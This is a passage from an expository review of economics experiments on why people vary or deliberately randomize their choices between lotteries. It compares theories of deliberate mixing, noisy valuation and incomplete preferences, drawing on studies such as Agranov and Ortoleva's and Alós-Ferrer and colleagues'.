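Agranov and Ortoleva then ran three short follow-ups, in each of which participants answered one question three times in a row. The first used the hard question in the third row of the table above, with stakes ten times higher. One option was an even chance of $45 or $5, and the other paid between $16 and $28. The participants were 26 students at the California Institute of Technology, who had plenty of training in probability. Half of them varied their answers, compared with 45% in the main experiment. If people mixed because they didn't bother over small sums or didn't understand odds, this group should have mixed much less.

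The other two follow-ups had no lotteries. In one, 47 students chose between $12 today with $10 in two weeks, and $3 today with $22 in two weeks, and 34% varied their choices. In the other, 57 students chose between $13 for each of three people, and a split of $17 for themselves, $27 for a second person and $1 for a third, and 42% varied. The experimenters paid only 6 of the 47 and 12 of the 57, so the incentives were weaker. Still, the results are hard to explain for any account that ties mixing to risk, because every option was certain and mixing introduced a risk that neither option had. People who are unsure how to weigh a two-week delay or a stranger's money might mix for the same reason as people who are unsure how to value a gamble, but the cautious formula for money lotteries doesn't cover such cases.

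### Choosing the weights on a slider

Feldman and Rehbeck (2022), in *Revealing a preference for mixtures*, let people choose a mixture directly, rather than inferring the preference from repeated answers. In the study, 144 students at the University of California, San Diego saw 79 pairs of lotteries over $2, $10 and $30. Neither lottery in a pair dominated the other. A slider with 101 positions ran from one lottery to the other, and a pie chart showed the resulting odds. In one pair, one lottery gave a 90% chance of $10 and a 10% chance of $30, and the other gave a 65% chance of $2 and a 35% chance of $30. Halfway along the slider, the chart would show 32.5% for $2, 45% for $10 and 22.5% for $30.

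Under expected utility theory, a student should push the slider to one end every time, except when the line joining the two lotteries has the same slope as the student's indifference curves. Those curves are parallel, so a student who mixes on lines with two different slopes violates the theory. This was true of 131 students (91%), while one student's choices fitted the theory. Mixtures made up 44.6% of all choices, and 136 students mixed at least once.

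This design rules out some other explanations of mixing. The chart shows a single lottery, so students don't need to reduce a two-stage gamble in their heads, and they see no separate bets to spread their money across. But with a slider, unlike a list of options, someone whose best point is at the end can only make mistakes towards the middle, so unsteady choices will look like mixtures. Results were similar when only positions at least five points from either end counted as mixtures, though that doesn't exclude larger errors.

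To see how much of the behavior was noise, Feldman and Rehbeck calculated how many of each student's 79 choices could fit a single stable ranking that respected dominance. They compared the results with those of 5,000 simulated people who left the slider near the middle and 5,000 who placed it at random. All 144 students were more consistent than 95% of the first group, and 141 were more consistent than 95% of the second, but only 14 were perfectly consistent. The mixtures seem to reflect preferences, with a fair amount of noise.

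The students then faced two of the pairs again, without the mixtures, three times in a row. If people vary their choices to build their favorite mixture, the share of times they pick each lottery should match their slider position. The correlation was 0.42 for one pair and 0.33 for the other. Much of the agreement came from students who chose the less risky lottery outright in both tasks. Without them, the correlations were 0.29 (86 students) and 0.56 (32 students).

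These correlations are positive but modest. Three answers allow only four weights (none, a third, two thirds, all), which would lower the correlations even if everyone had a fixed target. Feldman and Rehbeck call their results "far from the final word" because they used the slider for nearly all their questions and compared the two methods on only two pairs.

### Vouchers and university places

Dwenger, Kübler and Weizsäcker, proponents of the regret and responsibility theory, looked for mixing outside choices between money lotteries. *Flipping a Coin* (2014), a working-paper version of their study, reports several classroom experiments in Berlin. In the first, 69 students could choose either a €14 Starbucks voucher plus a €10 Amazon voucher or a €19 Starbucks voucher. They chose twice, knowing that the first choice would count with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.4, and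 28% of them gave two different answers.

A control group of 68 students made the choice only once, and 81% took the two-voucher package. If each answer reflected the same preference plus independent random error, about 81% of the students who chose twice should also have taken the package on their second choice, but only 64% did. They took it more often on the first choice than on the second, so they tended to pick the less popular prize when the choice was less likely to count. We would expect this pattern if people were deliberately building a 60:40 mixture in favor of the prize they prefer, and a model of independent errors doesn't predict it.

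The next experiment used a €19 Amazon voucher and a €19 Starbucks voucher. One group again chose twice, and 28% split their choices. Another group chose from a written list of the four possible outcomes, which were either voucher for certain or a 60:40 lottery favoring one or the other. In this group, 53% chose a lottery. Both groups could reach the same final probabilities, so on Machina's account they should have randomized equally often. Dwenger and colleagues had also predicted no difference, and suggest that the explicit lottery brought out people's attitudes to responsibility more strongly.

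However, the 53% could also come from students choosing at random. The experimenters deliberately chose vouchers that the typical student would find about equally good, and a student who picked one of the four options at random would choose a lottery half the time.

In a third experiment, people ranked four prizes on two separate lists, either of which might decide what they got. The two lists differed for 40% of 314 students, but for 15% of 194 readers of a social science institute's journal, about half of whom worked at the institute. The readers' prizes were worth about twice as much as the students'.

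This third task imitates a real decision. Germany's central clearinghouse filled university places in subjects such as medicine, pharmacy and psychology in three stages. Up to 20% of places went to applicants with the best school grades and up to 20% to those who had waited longest, and universities filled the rest by their own criteria. Applicants ranked up to six universities separately for each stage and submitted all three rankings at the same time. Among 224,016 first-time applicants between 2005 and 2008, 64% submitted different rankings for the grades stage and the final stage.

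Many applicants had good reasons to submit different rankings. The grades stage favored applicants who put a university first, so it made sense to leave out universities that were out of reach. A strong applicant might also list only a few favorites at the grades stage, to avoid being admitted to a less preferred university before the final stage. Dwenger and colleagues excluded applicants who might have had such a reason and those for whom one of the lists was unlikely to matter. Of the remaining 8,508 applicants, all with excellent grades, 14% still submitted different rankings.

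For three of the seven application rounds, Dwenger and colleagues could work out what would have happened if the inconsistent applicants had used their final-stage ranking in both stages. If that ranking was their true one, being inconsistent lowered the share who got their first choice from 87% to 66%.

These applicants weren't choosing between lotteries with known odds, and the rules were complicated. Dwenger and colleagues accept that they can't rule out mistaken beliefs about how the system worked, which is why they ran the simpler experiments. The published article, *Flipping a coin* (Dwenger, Kübler and Weizsäcker, 2018), adds a survey of applicants and concludes from it that they chose random allocations intentionally. Even so, the 14% are better evidence that some people leave important choices to chance than that they have bent indifference curves.

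The economist Steven Levitt used a website to invite people who couldn't make up their minds to toss a coin over major decisions, such as quitting a job or ending a relationship (NBER, *To Change, or Not to Change?*, 2016). In *Heads or Tails*, Levitt (2021) found that people whose coin came up for change were more likely to make the change and were happier six months later. This shows that undecided people will use a coin and that the result influences what they do. It doesn't show that they preferred the toss to both options, because nobody had to pay for it and everyone was free to ignore it. If change made people happier, they would on average have done better to change outright than to toss for it. Levitt interprets the results as a sign that people are too cautious about big changes.

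### Replications with a mouse tracker and with new lotteries

Adamo and Coricelli, in *Deliberate Stochastic Choice*, repeated the 2017 experiment with 49 students at the University of Southern California and recorded their mouse movements. The students had to start moving as soon as the options appeared. A path that bends towards one option before ending at the other suggests that the person felt torn, and the area between the path and a straight line measures how far it bent.

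The main result held up, with 84% of the students varying their choices when the repetitions were spaced out and 65% when they came in a row. The mouse paths bent as much on later repetitions as on the first when the questions were spaced out, but when they came in a row, the two later paths were much straighter than the first. Adamo and Coricelli take the straighter paths as a sign that people work out a plan on the first screen and then carry it out.

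The straighter paths suggest that people decided on the first screen, though anyone who remembers a question will move more directly the second time, whether or not they plan to mix. In the consecutive questions, however, paths bent more when students switched from their first answer than when they repeated it. This fits the planning explanation less well, because someone carrying out a plan shouldn't feel more torn when switching. The habit of moving to the same side of the screen could also cause the bend.

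Two other differences from the 2017 experiment matter more. When the questions were spaced out, 12 of the 49 students (24%) varied their answers to a dominated question, which hardly anyone had done in the original. None of them did so when the questions came in a row, so these look like errors that people avoid when they are paying attention. And in the hard questions, students who varied their answers in a row were no more likely than other students to vary them when the same question was spaced out, whereas in the original they were 14 percentage points more likely. Agranov and Ortoleva had argued that one motive explains variation in both settings. If the link is this weak, some of the variation in spaced-out questions probably comes from noise, even among people who also mix on purpose. But with only 49 students, the study could easily miss a link of moderate size.

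Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli (2025), in *Beyond Noise*, used the same design with different lotteries and 109 students in Rome. They counted how often a student's answer to a repeated question differed from their first answer. When the repetitions were spaced out, 34% of answers to easy questions and 38% of answers to hard ones differed. When the repetitions came in a row, the figures fell to 20% and 27%. They attributed the drop to lapses of attention or memory and considered the remaining variation deliberate. Students almost never changed their answers to questions with a dominated option.

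Mixing was common in the easy questions here but almost absent in those of the 2017 study, where "easy" meant something different. Manghi and colleagues used answers and response times from a pilot to pick their easy questions from a set in which no option was obviously better. One was a choice between a 37.5% chance of 10 and a 12.5% chance of 30, which have the same expected value.

Manghi and colleagues propose that people mix when the features that catch their attention favor different options. In one question, students chose between a 75% chance of 10 and a 25% chance of 30, or a 50% chance of 30, a 12.5% chance of 10 and a 37.5% chance of nothing. The second option has the higher average and the better chance of the top prize, but it can pay nothing. They suggest that people facing this kind of conflict mostly stay with one option and occasionally try for the big prize. In their regressions,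 students were most likely to depart from their first answer when they were picking the option with the better chance of the top prize in a question with this kind of conflict.

Part of this link may be mechanical. In several of these questions, students in the pilot mostly preferred the option with the smaller chance of the top prize. Anyone who starts with that option and switches, for whatever reason, moves to the one with the bigger chance. Once Manghi and colleagues account for conflict between features, people also mix significantly less when the expected values are further apart. Their claim that mixing doesn't depend on differences in expected value holds in their first regression, which doesn't account for that conflict. So their data are consistent with a large role for strength of preference, which noise models emphasize.

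### Testing convexity directly

All of these experiments test whether people mix, but Machina's theory and the cautious theory also require preferences to be convex. In *Revealed Convex Preference*, Quah and Tang (2026) show how to check whether any convex ranking can explain a given set of choices, without assuming a formula for the ranking.

Quah and Tang applied the test to an experiment by Alós-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in which 103 people faced 37 pairs of lotteries. For each pair, people could choose either lottery outright or mix the two with weights of 25:75, 50:50 or 75:25. Quah and Tang assumed reduction and treated the chosen option as at least as good as the other four. They then checked, for each person, whether any stable ranking could explain all 37 choices, and whether a convex one could.

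Quah and Tang ran the test under two conditions. The first required the ranking to respect only first-order dominance, and the second required it to respect second-order dominance as well. One lottery second-order dominates another if every risk-averse expected-utility maximizer prefers it, as with a sure $15 over an even chance of $25 or $5, so the second condition builds in risk aversion. To allow for slips, they also repeated the test after dropping up to four of each person's answers, choosing the ones whose removal helped the most. The table gives the number of people, out of 103, whose remaining answers fit.

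| Answers set aside (at most) | First-order dominance: any ranking | First-order dominance: convex ranking | Second-order dominance: any ranking | Second-order dominance: convex ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 20 | 19 |
| 1 | 103 | 103 | 46 | 34 |
| 2 | 103 | 103 | 72 | 57 |
| 3 | 103 | 103 | 82 | 74 |
| 4 | 103 | 103 | 92 | 80 |

Everyone whose choices fit some ranking that respects first-order dominance also fits a convex one that does. However, any choice from a single pair of lotteries is compatible with convex preferences, so a test of convexity can fail only when choices from different pairs conflict, and first-order dominance alone seldom makes them conflict. Expected-utility preferences also count as convex, because a mixture of two lotteries is never worse than the worse one. Passing the test therefore doesn't show that a person strictly prefers to mix.

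Requiring second-order dominance cuts the number of people who fit some ranking from 100 to 20, with no answers set aside and before convexity is imposed. Taken literally, most people's choices contradict the combination of a stable ranking and consistent risk aversion. The version of cautious expected utility with only risk-averse utility functions implies both second-order dominance and convexity, so at most 19 of the 103 people could have followed it without a slip, and at most 57 with two slips.

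If we allow two slips, 72 people fit a risk-averse ranking, but only 57 fit one that is also convex. Every risk-averse ranking that fits the other 15 people's answers places some mixture below both of its parts, so at least some of the time they would rather not mix.

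## The view that choices vary because valuation is noisy

Fifteen people in the convexity test gave answers that only a ranking with some dislike of mixing could explain. In an earlier part of the experiment, participants had answered each question four times, and *Why Is Choice Stochastic?* (Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues, 2025) reports that 100 of the 103 contradicted themselves at least once. So people's answers can vary even when they have no wish to mix.

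A person with a favorite option could still choose differently from one time to the next because they judge its value imprecisely, much as someone comparing two lines by eye sometimes mistakes the shorter one for the longer. If one line is twice as long as the other, they give the same answer every time. If the lines are nearly equal, their answer varies, even though they are trying to get it right each time.

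*Stochastic heuristics for decisions under risk and uncertainty* summarizes evidence that people choose more consistently when they like one option much better than the other, and usually take longer when the two are close. Psychologists have found the same pattern in judgments of length, brightness and the number of dots in a moving cloud. Economists call the size of the utility gap between two options the strength of preference. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues argue that this strength explains most of the variation that others attribute to a taste for mixing.

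### Adding noise to utility

In a random utility model, a person chooses lottery x over lottery y if

u(x) − u(y) + ε > 0,

where u(x) and u(y) are the expected utilities of the two lotteries and ε is noise that changes with every choice and favors neither option on average. If the noise follows a bell-shaped curve called the logistic distribution, the result is the logit model, in which the chance of choosing x is

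P(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(x) − u(y)) / s)).

The number s sets the amount of noise.

The person whose utility is the square root of the money chooses between a sure $15 and a gamble that pays $25 or $5. Without noise, they would take the sure money when the chance of $25 is 0.55 and the gamble when it is 0.60 or more. With s = 0.2, they choose as follows.

| Chance of $25 | Utility of the gamble minus utility of $15 | How often they take the gamble | Chance that four answers aren't all the same |
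|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | −0.117 | 36% | 81% |
| 0.60 | 0.021 | 53% | 87% |
| 0.70 | 0.298 | 82% | 56% |
| 0.80 | 0.574 | 95% | 20% |

The variation in this person's choices only harms them. When the chance is 0.70, they take the sure $15 nearly one time in five and would be better off if they never did. But an observer who sees only how often they choose each option can't distinguish them from someone who wants to mix.

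### When risk aversion itself fluctuates

Noise can also enter through the person's attitude to risk, whereas in the logit example it shifts the value of a whole lottery. Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, contrast noise in lottery values with random expected utility, in which the person's tastes change from one choice to the next. Random-parameter models are a simple version of random expected utility in which only one number varies, usually the degree of risk aversion.

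Suppose that a person's utility is x to the power a, where a is equally likely to take any value from 0.3 to 0.7 and lower values mean more caution. Whatever the value of a, the person takes the sure $15 when the chance of $25 is 0.55 and the gamble when it is 0.65 or higher. Their choices vary only between these chances, and at 0.60 they take the gamble about six times in ten.

Noise added to a lottery's value can reverse any preference, including a preference for a dominant lottery, and does so most easily when the utility gap is small. Fluctuating risk aversion changes a choice only when a more cautious person and a bolder one would disagree, which never happens when one lottery dominates the other.

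If both preferences and choices are noisy, the option that a person chooses more often need not be the one they usually prefer. *Noisy Preferences in Risky Choice* gives the example of an even chance of $10 or nothing against a sure $5. The exponent a in the person's utility function is equally likely to take any value from 0.4 to 1.4, so they prefer the sure $5 six times out of ten. Once the choice itself is also noisy, however, they pick the gamble 53% of the time. This happens because the gamble is better by about 3 points of utility when a is 1.4, while the sure $5 is better by only 0.65 when a is 0.4, so noise often reverses the preference for the sure $5 but seldom the preference for the gamble.

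### Gathering evidence up to a threshold

Neither model explains where the noise comes from or how long a choice should take. The drift-diffusion model, which the psychologist Roger Ratcliff introduced in 1978, addresses both. A person facing options p and q doesn't know at a glance which is better, but receives a stream of noisy signals about it, perhaps from memory or from looking back and forth between the two. They keep a running total X of the signals, which starts at zero. In the version that Agranov and Ortoleva use, the total changes from one moment to the next by

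X(t) = X(t − 1) + α(u(p) − u(q)) + ε(t).

The middle term is the drift, which pushes the total towards the better option, and ε is the noise in the latest signal. The person chooses p when the total reaches an upper threshold b and q when it reaches −b, and otherwise waits for another signal. When the utility gap is small, the drift is weak, so the total takes longer to reach a threshold and more often reaches the wrong one.

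Fudenberg, Newey and colleagues (2019), in *Testing the Drift-Diffusion Model*, derive a formula that ties the thresholds to the choice frequencies. When time runs continuously, the thresholds stay constant and the noise has a standard size, the formula reduces to

ln(P / (1 − P)) = 2 × b × drift,

where P is the chance of choosing the better option. This is the logit model again, with the thresholds determining how much noise there is. The average decision time also follows from the drift and the threshold. In the table, time is in arbitrary units.

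| Drift | Better option chosen, b = 1 | Average time, b = 1 | Better option chosen, b = 2 | Average time, b = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 55% | 1.00 | 60% | 3.95 |
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 | 88% | 3.05 |
| 1.0 | 88% | 0.76 | 98% | 1.93 |

Of two people who both pick the better option 88% of the time, one may have a strong preference and decide quickly, while the other has a preference half as strong but deliberates longer. In *Algorithmic Decision Processes* (2023), the utility gap inferred from choices is the gap in the brain multiplied by the threshold. Decision times help to separate the gap from the threshold. They can also reveal which option a person really prefers when choice frequencies are misleading. *Time will tell* (2018) shows that x is the true favorite if, by every deadline, the person is more likely to have chosen x than y.

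In the simple version of the model, the thresholds are constant, so slow decisions should be as accurate as quick ones. In many experiments, though, people's slow decisions are less likely to match their usual choices. Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Optimal Sequential Sampling*, explain this by supposing that people don't know in advance how much the options differ in value. Someone who has thought for a long time without reaching a threshold can infer that the options are nearly equal, so more thinking isn't worth the time. They should then settle for less evidence, and the thresholds therefore move towards zero over time.

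Lee and Pezzulo (2026) note in *Choice-induced preference change under a sequential sampling model framework* that choices are slower and less predictable when the options are close in value, and also when people are less certain what each option is worth to them.

### What else noise can imitate

Noise could also explain the link between mixing and Allais-type choices, which looked like support for the cautious model. The second Allais question is the first with every chance of winning divided by four, so under expected utility the utility gap between the options also shrinks to a quarter. Suppose a logit chooser prefers the sure sum by one unit of noise. They choose it 73% of the time, but choose the safer option in the second question only 56% of the time. They therefore show the Allais pattern (safe, then risky) in 32% of cases and the reverse in 15%, even though they obey expected utility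 apart from the noise. Noisier people would vary their answers more and break expected utility more often, so the two would be correlated even if nobody liked mixing.

The Allais pattern persists after allowing for noise, though. Echenique and Tserenjigmid propose a stricter test that counts a preference only when people choose an option more than half the time, because this kind of noise can't make people choose the option they truly prefer less than half the time. Applying it to 143 studies, they find the Allais pattern in 41% and the reverse in 7%.

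Noise may also explain the old finding that people look more cautious when they choose between two gambles than when they put a price on each. In *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026) collected 323 earlier experiments and added 424 from two recent papers. The finding held in 70–80% of them, but 80–90% were statistically compatible with stable preferences and noise. This is partly because noise allows so many different results. Even under their strictest assumptions, half of all conceivable results would have been compatible. When they used more detailed data on the same individuals, and assumed that both noise and tastes follow a normal distribution, they rejected stable preferences in about 80% of 84 groups of questions, though the deviations had no consistent direction.

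### A second look at the 2017 questions

Agranov and Ortoleva concluded from their data that the difficulty of a question predicted who varied their answers, while the utility gap had little predictive power. In one of their regressions, students were 49 percentage points more likely to vary their answers when a question was hard, holding the gap in expected value fixed.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues reply that the hard and easy labels are a rough measure of the utility gap. The lotteries' expected values differ by 0 to 7.25 tokens in the four hard questions and by 15 to 59.75 in the three easy ones. Agranov and Ortoleva picked the hard questions for their evenly split choices and slow answers, which are what a small utility gap produces. In a regression that includes both the label and the gap, the label's coefficient will then tend to pick up some of the gap's effect.

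This objection is correct as far as it goes. The 2017 questions can't separate the gap from whatever else makes a question hard. But for the same reason they can't show that the gap is the cause. The only remaining evidence lies in the differences among the hard questions:

| Hard question | Gap in expected value (tokens) | Varied when spaced out | Varied when in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38, 38, 38, 77 or 16, 16, 94, 94 | 7.25 | 39% | 48% |
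| 6, 84, 105, 200 or 54, 60, 117, 135 | 7.25 | 48% | 33% |
| 10, 10, 90, 90 or 32, 45, 45, 56 | 5.5 | 45% | 45% |
| 13, 30, 51, 81 or 19, 32, 38, 86 | 0 | 51% | 38% |

When the repetitions were spaced out, students varied their choices most on the question with no gap, as the noise view predicts. When the repetitions came in a row, the gap made no visible difference. Four questions are too few to be conclusive, and expected value is only a stand-in for utility, but the noise view seems to fit the choices better when repetitions are spaced out.

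### Five urns

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues then ran the experiment with 103 students at the University of Zurich. In the first part, which had 168 rounds, 37 pairs of lotteries appeared four times each, in random order, and another 20 pairs appeared once. Seven of the repeated pairs came from the 2017 study, and the other 30 ranged from easy to hard choices.

The 20 single pairs served to estimate a utility function for each student, of the form 1 − exp(−rx), where a larger r means more risk aversion. This function then gave the utility gap in each of the 37 repeated pairs. Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani explain in *Strength of preference and decisions under risk* why the estimates had to come from separate choices. Models of risky choice usually assume that people are less consistent when the utility gap is small, so researchers who fit such a model to a set of choices can't use those same choices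 to test the assumption.

In the second part, students saw the 37 pairs again and chose one of five urns for each pair. Every urn held four balls, and the color of the ball the computer drew decided which lottery the student received. The urns contained from zero to four balls for the first lottery, matching every proportion a student could have produced by answering four times in the first part.

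| | Hard pairs | New pairs | Easy pairs | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied their four answers | 50% | 16% | 1% | 19% |
| Chose an urn with both lotteries | 49% | 24% | 1% | 25% |

Both kinds of mixing became rarer as the utility gap grew. Across the 37 pairs, the correlation between the average gap and how consistently students answered was 0.71. The corresponding correlation for the urns was 0.66.

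Those correlations are between averages, which smooth out much of the noise in individual answers. In the regressions on individual answers, the utility gap alone explained about 5% of the variation in consistency. The theory predicts erratic individual answers, so a low figure isn't surprising. A bigger problem for the theory is that, for the seven pairs from 2017, adding labels for hard and dominated pairs raised the share from 8% to 25%. The labels shouldn't add so much if they only restated the gap. Perhaps 20 choices are too few to estimate a student's utility function precisely, or perhaps hard questions have some feature besides a small gap, such as options that are good in different ways.

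The link with the utility gap does not count against deliberate mixing either, because most theories of deliberate mixing also predict that people mix mainly when the options are close in value. The cautious person with two utility functions, for instance, preferred a coin toss to either of two lotteries that each paid $10 on average. If we add the same sum to both prizes of one lottery, the person still prefers the coin toss only if the sum is below about 42 cents. Above that, the person chooses the better lottery outright.

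### What a 15% match can show

If students vary their answers to obtain a mixture, the proportions in their four answers should equal those in the urn they choose. Students chose a mixed urn in 945 cases, where a case is one student facing one pair. The proportions matched in only 144 of these, or 15%. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues reject the hypothesis that people vary their answers to produce the mixture they choose when offered mixtures directly.

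A perfect match would be too much to expect, because the repetitions were scattered among 168 rounds and students couldn't plan to pick a lottery exactly three times out of four. A fairer version of the hypothesis is that students who want a 75:25 mixture pick at random in their heads each time, with those odds. They would then choose the lottery exactly three times in 42% of cases, and students who want an even mixture would split their answers two and two in 37.5% of cases. Given the urns that students chose, this process would produce a match in about 41% of cases, still far more than 15%.

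The problem is clearest among the students who chose the even urn. They gave four identical answers in 181 of 337 cases, or 54%. If they had been tossing a coin in their heads, they would have done so one time in eight. The coarseness of the urns can't account for this, because someone whose ideal was 62.5:37.5, halfway to the next urn, would still give four identical answers only 17% of the time.

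| | Chose a mixed urn | Chose an unmixed urn | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers varied | 364 | 352 | 716 |
| Same answer four times | 581 | 2,514 | 3,095 |
| Total | 945 | 2,866 | 3,811 |

The 352 cases in the top row are the best evidence for noise. In about half of the cases where students had varied their answers, they turned down every mixture they were offered, so it is hard to believe they had done so to get one. Students were much more likely to choose a mixed urn after varying their answers (51%) than after giving the same answer four times (19%), but a small utility gap could cause both the varying and the choice of a mixed urn.

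Noise in the four answers does little to explain why some students chose a mixed urn but did not reproduce the mixture, because noise would tend to make the answers vary more, and they varied too little. Noise in the choice of urn is a more plausible explanation. Students chose an urn only once for each pair, so nobody knows how often they would have picked the same one again. If some students who had a favorite chose a mixed urn carelessly or on a whim, we would expect many of them to have given four identical answers. That would weaken the test, but it would also mean that fewer people wanted a mixture than the 25% suggests.

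A third possibility, which the data can't exclude, is that students liked the mixture when they saw it in an urn but never thought of producing it themselves. Someone who expects to see a question only once may simply pick the lottery they like better. The 15% refutes the exact form of the hypothesis, and it is also strong evidence that people don't use scattered repetitions to build the mixture they would choose outright. It doesn't show that they have no taste for mixtures, and 82% of the students chose a mixed urn at least once.

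### Halving the prizes and charging for the coin

The urn experiment shows only that mixing and small utility gaps occur together. In a second experiment, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues changed the gap directly. They showed 225 people online the same 37 pairs of lotteries twice and let them choose either lottery or a free coin toss. One of the two times, a "tax" halved every prize, which shrinks the utility gap for most plausible utility functions. For the person with square-root utility, the gap falls by 29%, and with the same noise as before they would take the 0.70 gamble 74% of the time instead of 82%.

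People tossed the coin in 4.66% of the choices without the tax and 5.48% of those with it. The increase is in the predicted direction and statistically significant, but it amounts to less than one extra toss per 100 choices. Strength of preference would also lead us to expect a larger increase in the hard pairs. Instead, tosses rose from 4.66% to 6.22% in the hard pairs and from 4.22% to 8.66% in the easy pairs, where the gap remained large even after the tax. The higher rate in easy pairs under the tax rests on about 20 extra tosses, so it could be chance. But it looks more like people taking less care over smaller sums than like people finding the choices harder.

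In a third experiment, 221 people faced the seven pairs from 2017 eight times each, four times without a coin and four times with one that cost nothing, £0.10, £0.30 or £0.50.

| Cost of the coin toss | How often people chose it |
|---|---|
| Free | 11.89% |
| £0.10 | 5.88% |
| £0.30 | 3.75% |
| £0.50 | 3.81% |

On average, people chose the costly coin 4.5% of the time, and 165 of the 221 never paid for it. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues conclude that deliberate randomization is real but infrequent, which is a fair reading of the frequencies. The other 56 people, a quarter of the group, paid at least once, compared with 29% in the 2017 experiment. The share of people willing to pay for a coin was therefore similar in both studies, but the newer one shows that they rarely do so.

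Noise could explain some of these purchases. The figures for £0.30 and £0.50 are almost identical, as they might be if a few people were clicking on the coin without regard to its price. The drop from free to £0.10 is harder to explain by random clicking, because it shows that many people noticed the price. But strength of preference doesn't explain the purchases well either. The utility gap didn't significantly predict who tossed the coin, and people who varied their answers more were hardly more likely to toss it (a correlation of 0.07). The experiment was not a good test of either relationship, because it used only seven pairs and the only mixture it offered was a 50:50 coin.

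Strength of preference could still partly explain why people toss coins at all. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues suggest that a person who has struggled to choose between closely matched options may toss a coin just to be done with the decision. They use near-indifference to explain a 2024 experiment by Shi and colleagues, in which people could let a computer choose at random for free or pay a small fee to choose for themselves. About 78% took the random choice at least once. The experimenters had used each person's earlier choices to build pairs whose options grew closer and closer in value, so choosing was often hardly worth the fee.

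### The repetitions in a row

The repeated choices in these experiments were all scattered, whereas Agranov and Ortoleva's main evidence came from students who varied their answers after being told that questions would be repeated in a row. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues call that result "convincing evidence" that people like to randomize when the opportunity is explicit and obvious, though they add in a footnote that announcing the repetitions may have led students to think the experimenters wanted varied answers.

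Noise could also make people change their answers to a repeated question if they gather new evidence each time, which Agranov and Ortoleva assume they don't. If that evidence comes from noisy signals in the brain, people may gather it again on every screen, whether they want to or not. *A reinforcement learning diffusion decision model for value-based decisions* points out that researchers who fit the standard drift-diffusion model treat repeated choices as independent. Students might have given their second and third answers faster only because they had already read the lotteries, which would not make their decisions less noisy.

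Response times are evidence against this view. If students had weighed the options afresh on each screen, hard questions should have kept taking longer than easy ones, even after the students had read the lotteries. Yet students gave their second and third answers to hard questions about as fast as to questions where one lottery dominated the other. Agranov and Ortoleva's software recorded only whole seconds, so it could have missed a small difference, but fresh decisions should have produced a larger one.

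People's reports about their own behavior also differ between the two settings. Most of the students who varied their answers to questions repeated in a row said they did so on purpose. In the third experiment by Alós-Ferrer and colleagues, where repetitions were scattered, 90% of the participants noticed them, and 84% of those had tried to be consistent. Of the 31 people who hadn't tried, twelve described changing their minds, and ten mentioned hedging or something like it. One person explained that "the chance might balance out" if they answered differently now and then.

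Alós-Ferrer and colleagues warn that people often don't know why they acted and make up a reason when asked. That applies to both sets of replies, including those from people who had tried to be consistent. Still, it would be odd if this led people to claim a plan in one setting and deny it in the other. A simpler explanation is that most people try to be consistent when a question returns unexpectedly, and many choose to spread their answers when they know that three identical questions are coming.

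If so, the 15% comes from the setting least favorable to deliberate mixing. Feldman and Rehbeck came closer to testing the favorable setting when they compared slider positions with people's answers to a question they knew they would face three times in a row, but the correlations were modest. A better test would announce the repetitions, offer urns that match every possible split, and ask each urn question more than once, so that we could compare the mismatch between the two tasks with people's inconsistency within each task.

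## The view that people mix because they cannot tell which option they prefer

People who want a mixture and people who choose noisily both have a ranking of the options. On a third view, some people have no ranking for some pairs of lotteries. They neither prefer one lottery to the other nor find the two equally good. Expected utility theory rules this out with its completeness axiom, which requires that, for any two options, a person likes one at least as much as the other. *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty* (Cettolin and Riedl, 2015) quotes Robert Aumann's 1962 complaint that the axiom is "inaccurate as a description of real life" and hard to accept even as an ideal.

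Being unable to compare two lotteries is different from being indifferent between them. An indifferent person will take whichever lottery we improve by a cent, but a person who can't compare them may still be unable to choose after we add a dollar to one.

### Several utility functions that must agree

The usual model of incomplete preferences gives a person a set of utility functions instead of one. The person prefers lottery p to lottery q only if every function in the set gives p the higher expected utility. If the functions disagree, the person has no preference between the two.

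The lotteries p and q that illustrated cautious expected utility also illustrate this view. One utility function values p at $9.60 and q at $10, and the other does the reverse, so the person can't rank them. If we add 20 cents to both of p's prizes, the person still can't rank them, because the first function still favors q. Both functions favor p only after we add about 42 cents to each prize.

A coin toss between p and q is worth $9.80 under either function. Under the first function it is better than p and worse than q, and under the second the reverse is true. Any expected utility function places a mixture between its two parts, so the mixture is never the best option under any of the person's functions, and they have no reason to seek it out. But they have no reason to avoid it either, and if they must give an answer, tossing a coin spares them from inventing a reason for one. Shi, Qiu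 and colleagues (2024), in *Consciously stochastic in preference reversals*, draw on a theory by Kfir Eliaz and Efe Ok in which people may choose anything that isn't clearly worse than another available option. Eliaz and Ok imagine such a person saying, "I'd flip a coin, I guess".

A cautious person, as described by cautious expected utility, can have the same two utility functions, but settles every disagreement between them by going with the lowest certainty equivalent. This rule fills the gaps in the ranking and puts the coin toss first, so the cautious person would pay for it. This person also stops wanting it at the same 42 cents, so we couldn't tell the two people apart from their choices between p and q alone.

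The person with gaps in their preferences and the cautious person differ when one option is cash. The person with gaps can't rank the gamble p against any sure sum between $9.60 and $10, so they might toss a coin between p and, say, $9.80. The cautious person never gains by mixing a gamble with a sure sum.

This view is weak because it allows mixing but does not predict it. Adeney points out that if a person has no preference, theory gives no more reason to expect a mixture than an outright choice. To predict mixing, we have to add the assumption that people randomize when they are unsure.

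### A blurred region around indifference

A closely related idea is that people's preferences are imprecise. The economists David Butler and Graham Loomes have done much to develop it. Asked what sure sum is as good as a particular gamble, a person might be confident that $4 is too little and $12 is too much, but hesitate over amounts from $6 to $9. They may lean one way within that range, but without confidence. Experimenters have usually measured the range by letting people report that they are unsure, and these reports don't affect what they earn.

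Imprecise preferences don't by themselves make a mixture attractive. Agranov and Ortoleva note that theories of imprecise preferences typically assume that a person forms a rough impression of each option and then maximizes expected utility based on it. Such a person gains nothing by flipping a coin to choose, unless they find deciding unpleasant or would rather not be responsible for the result.

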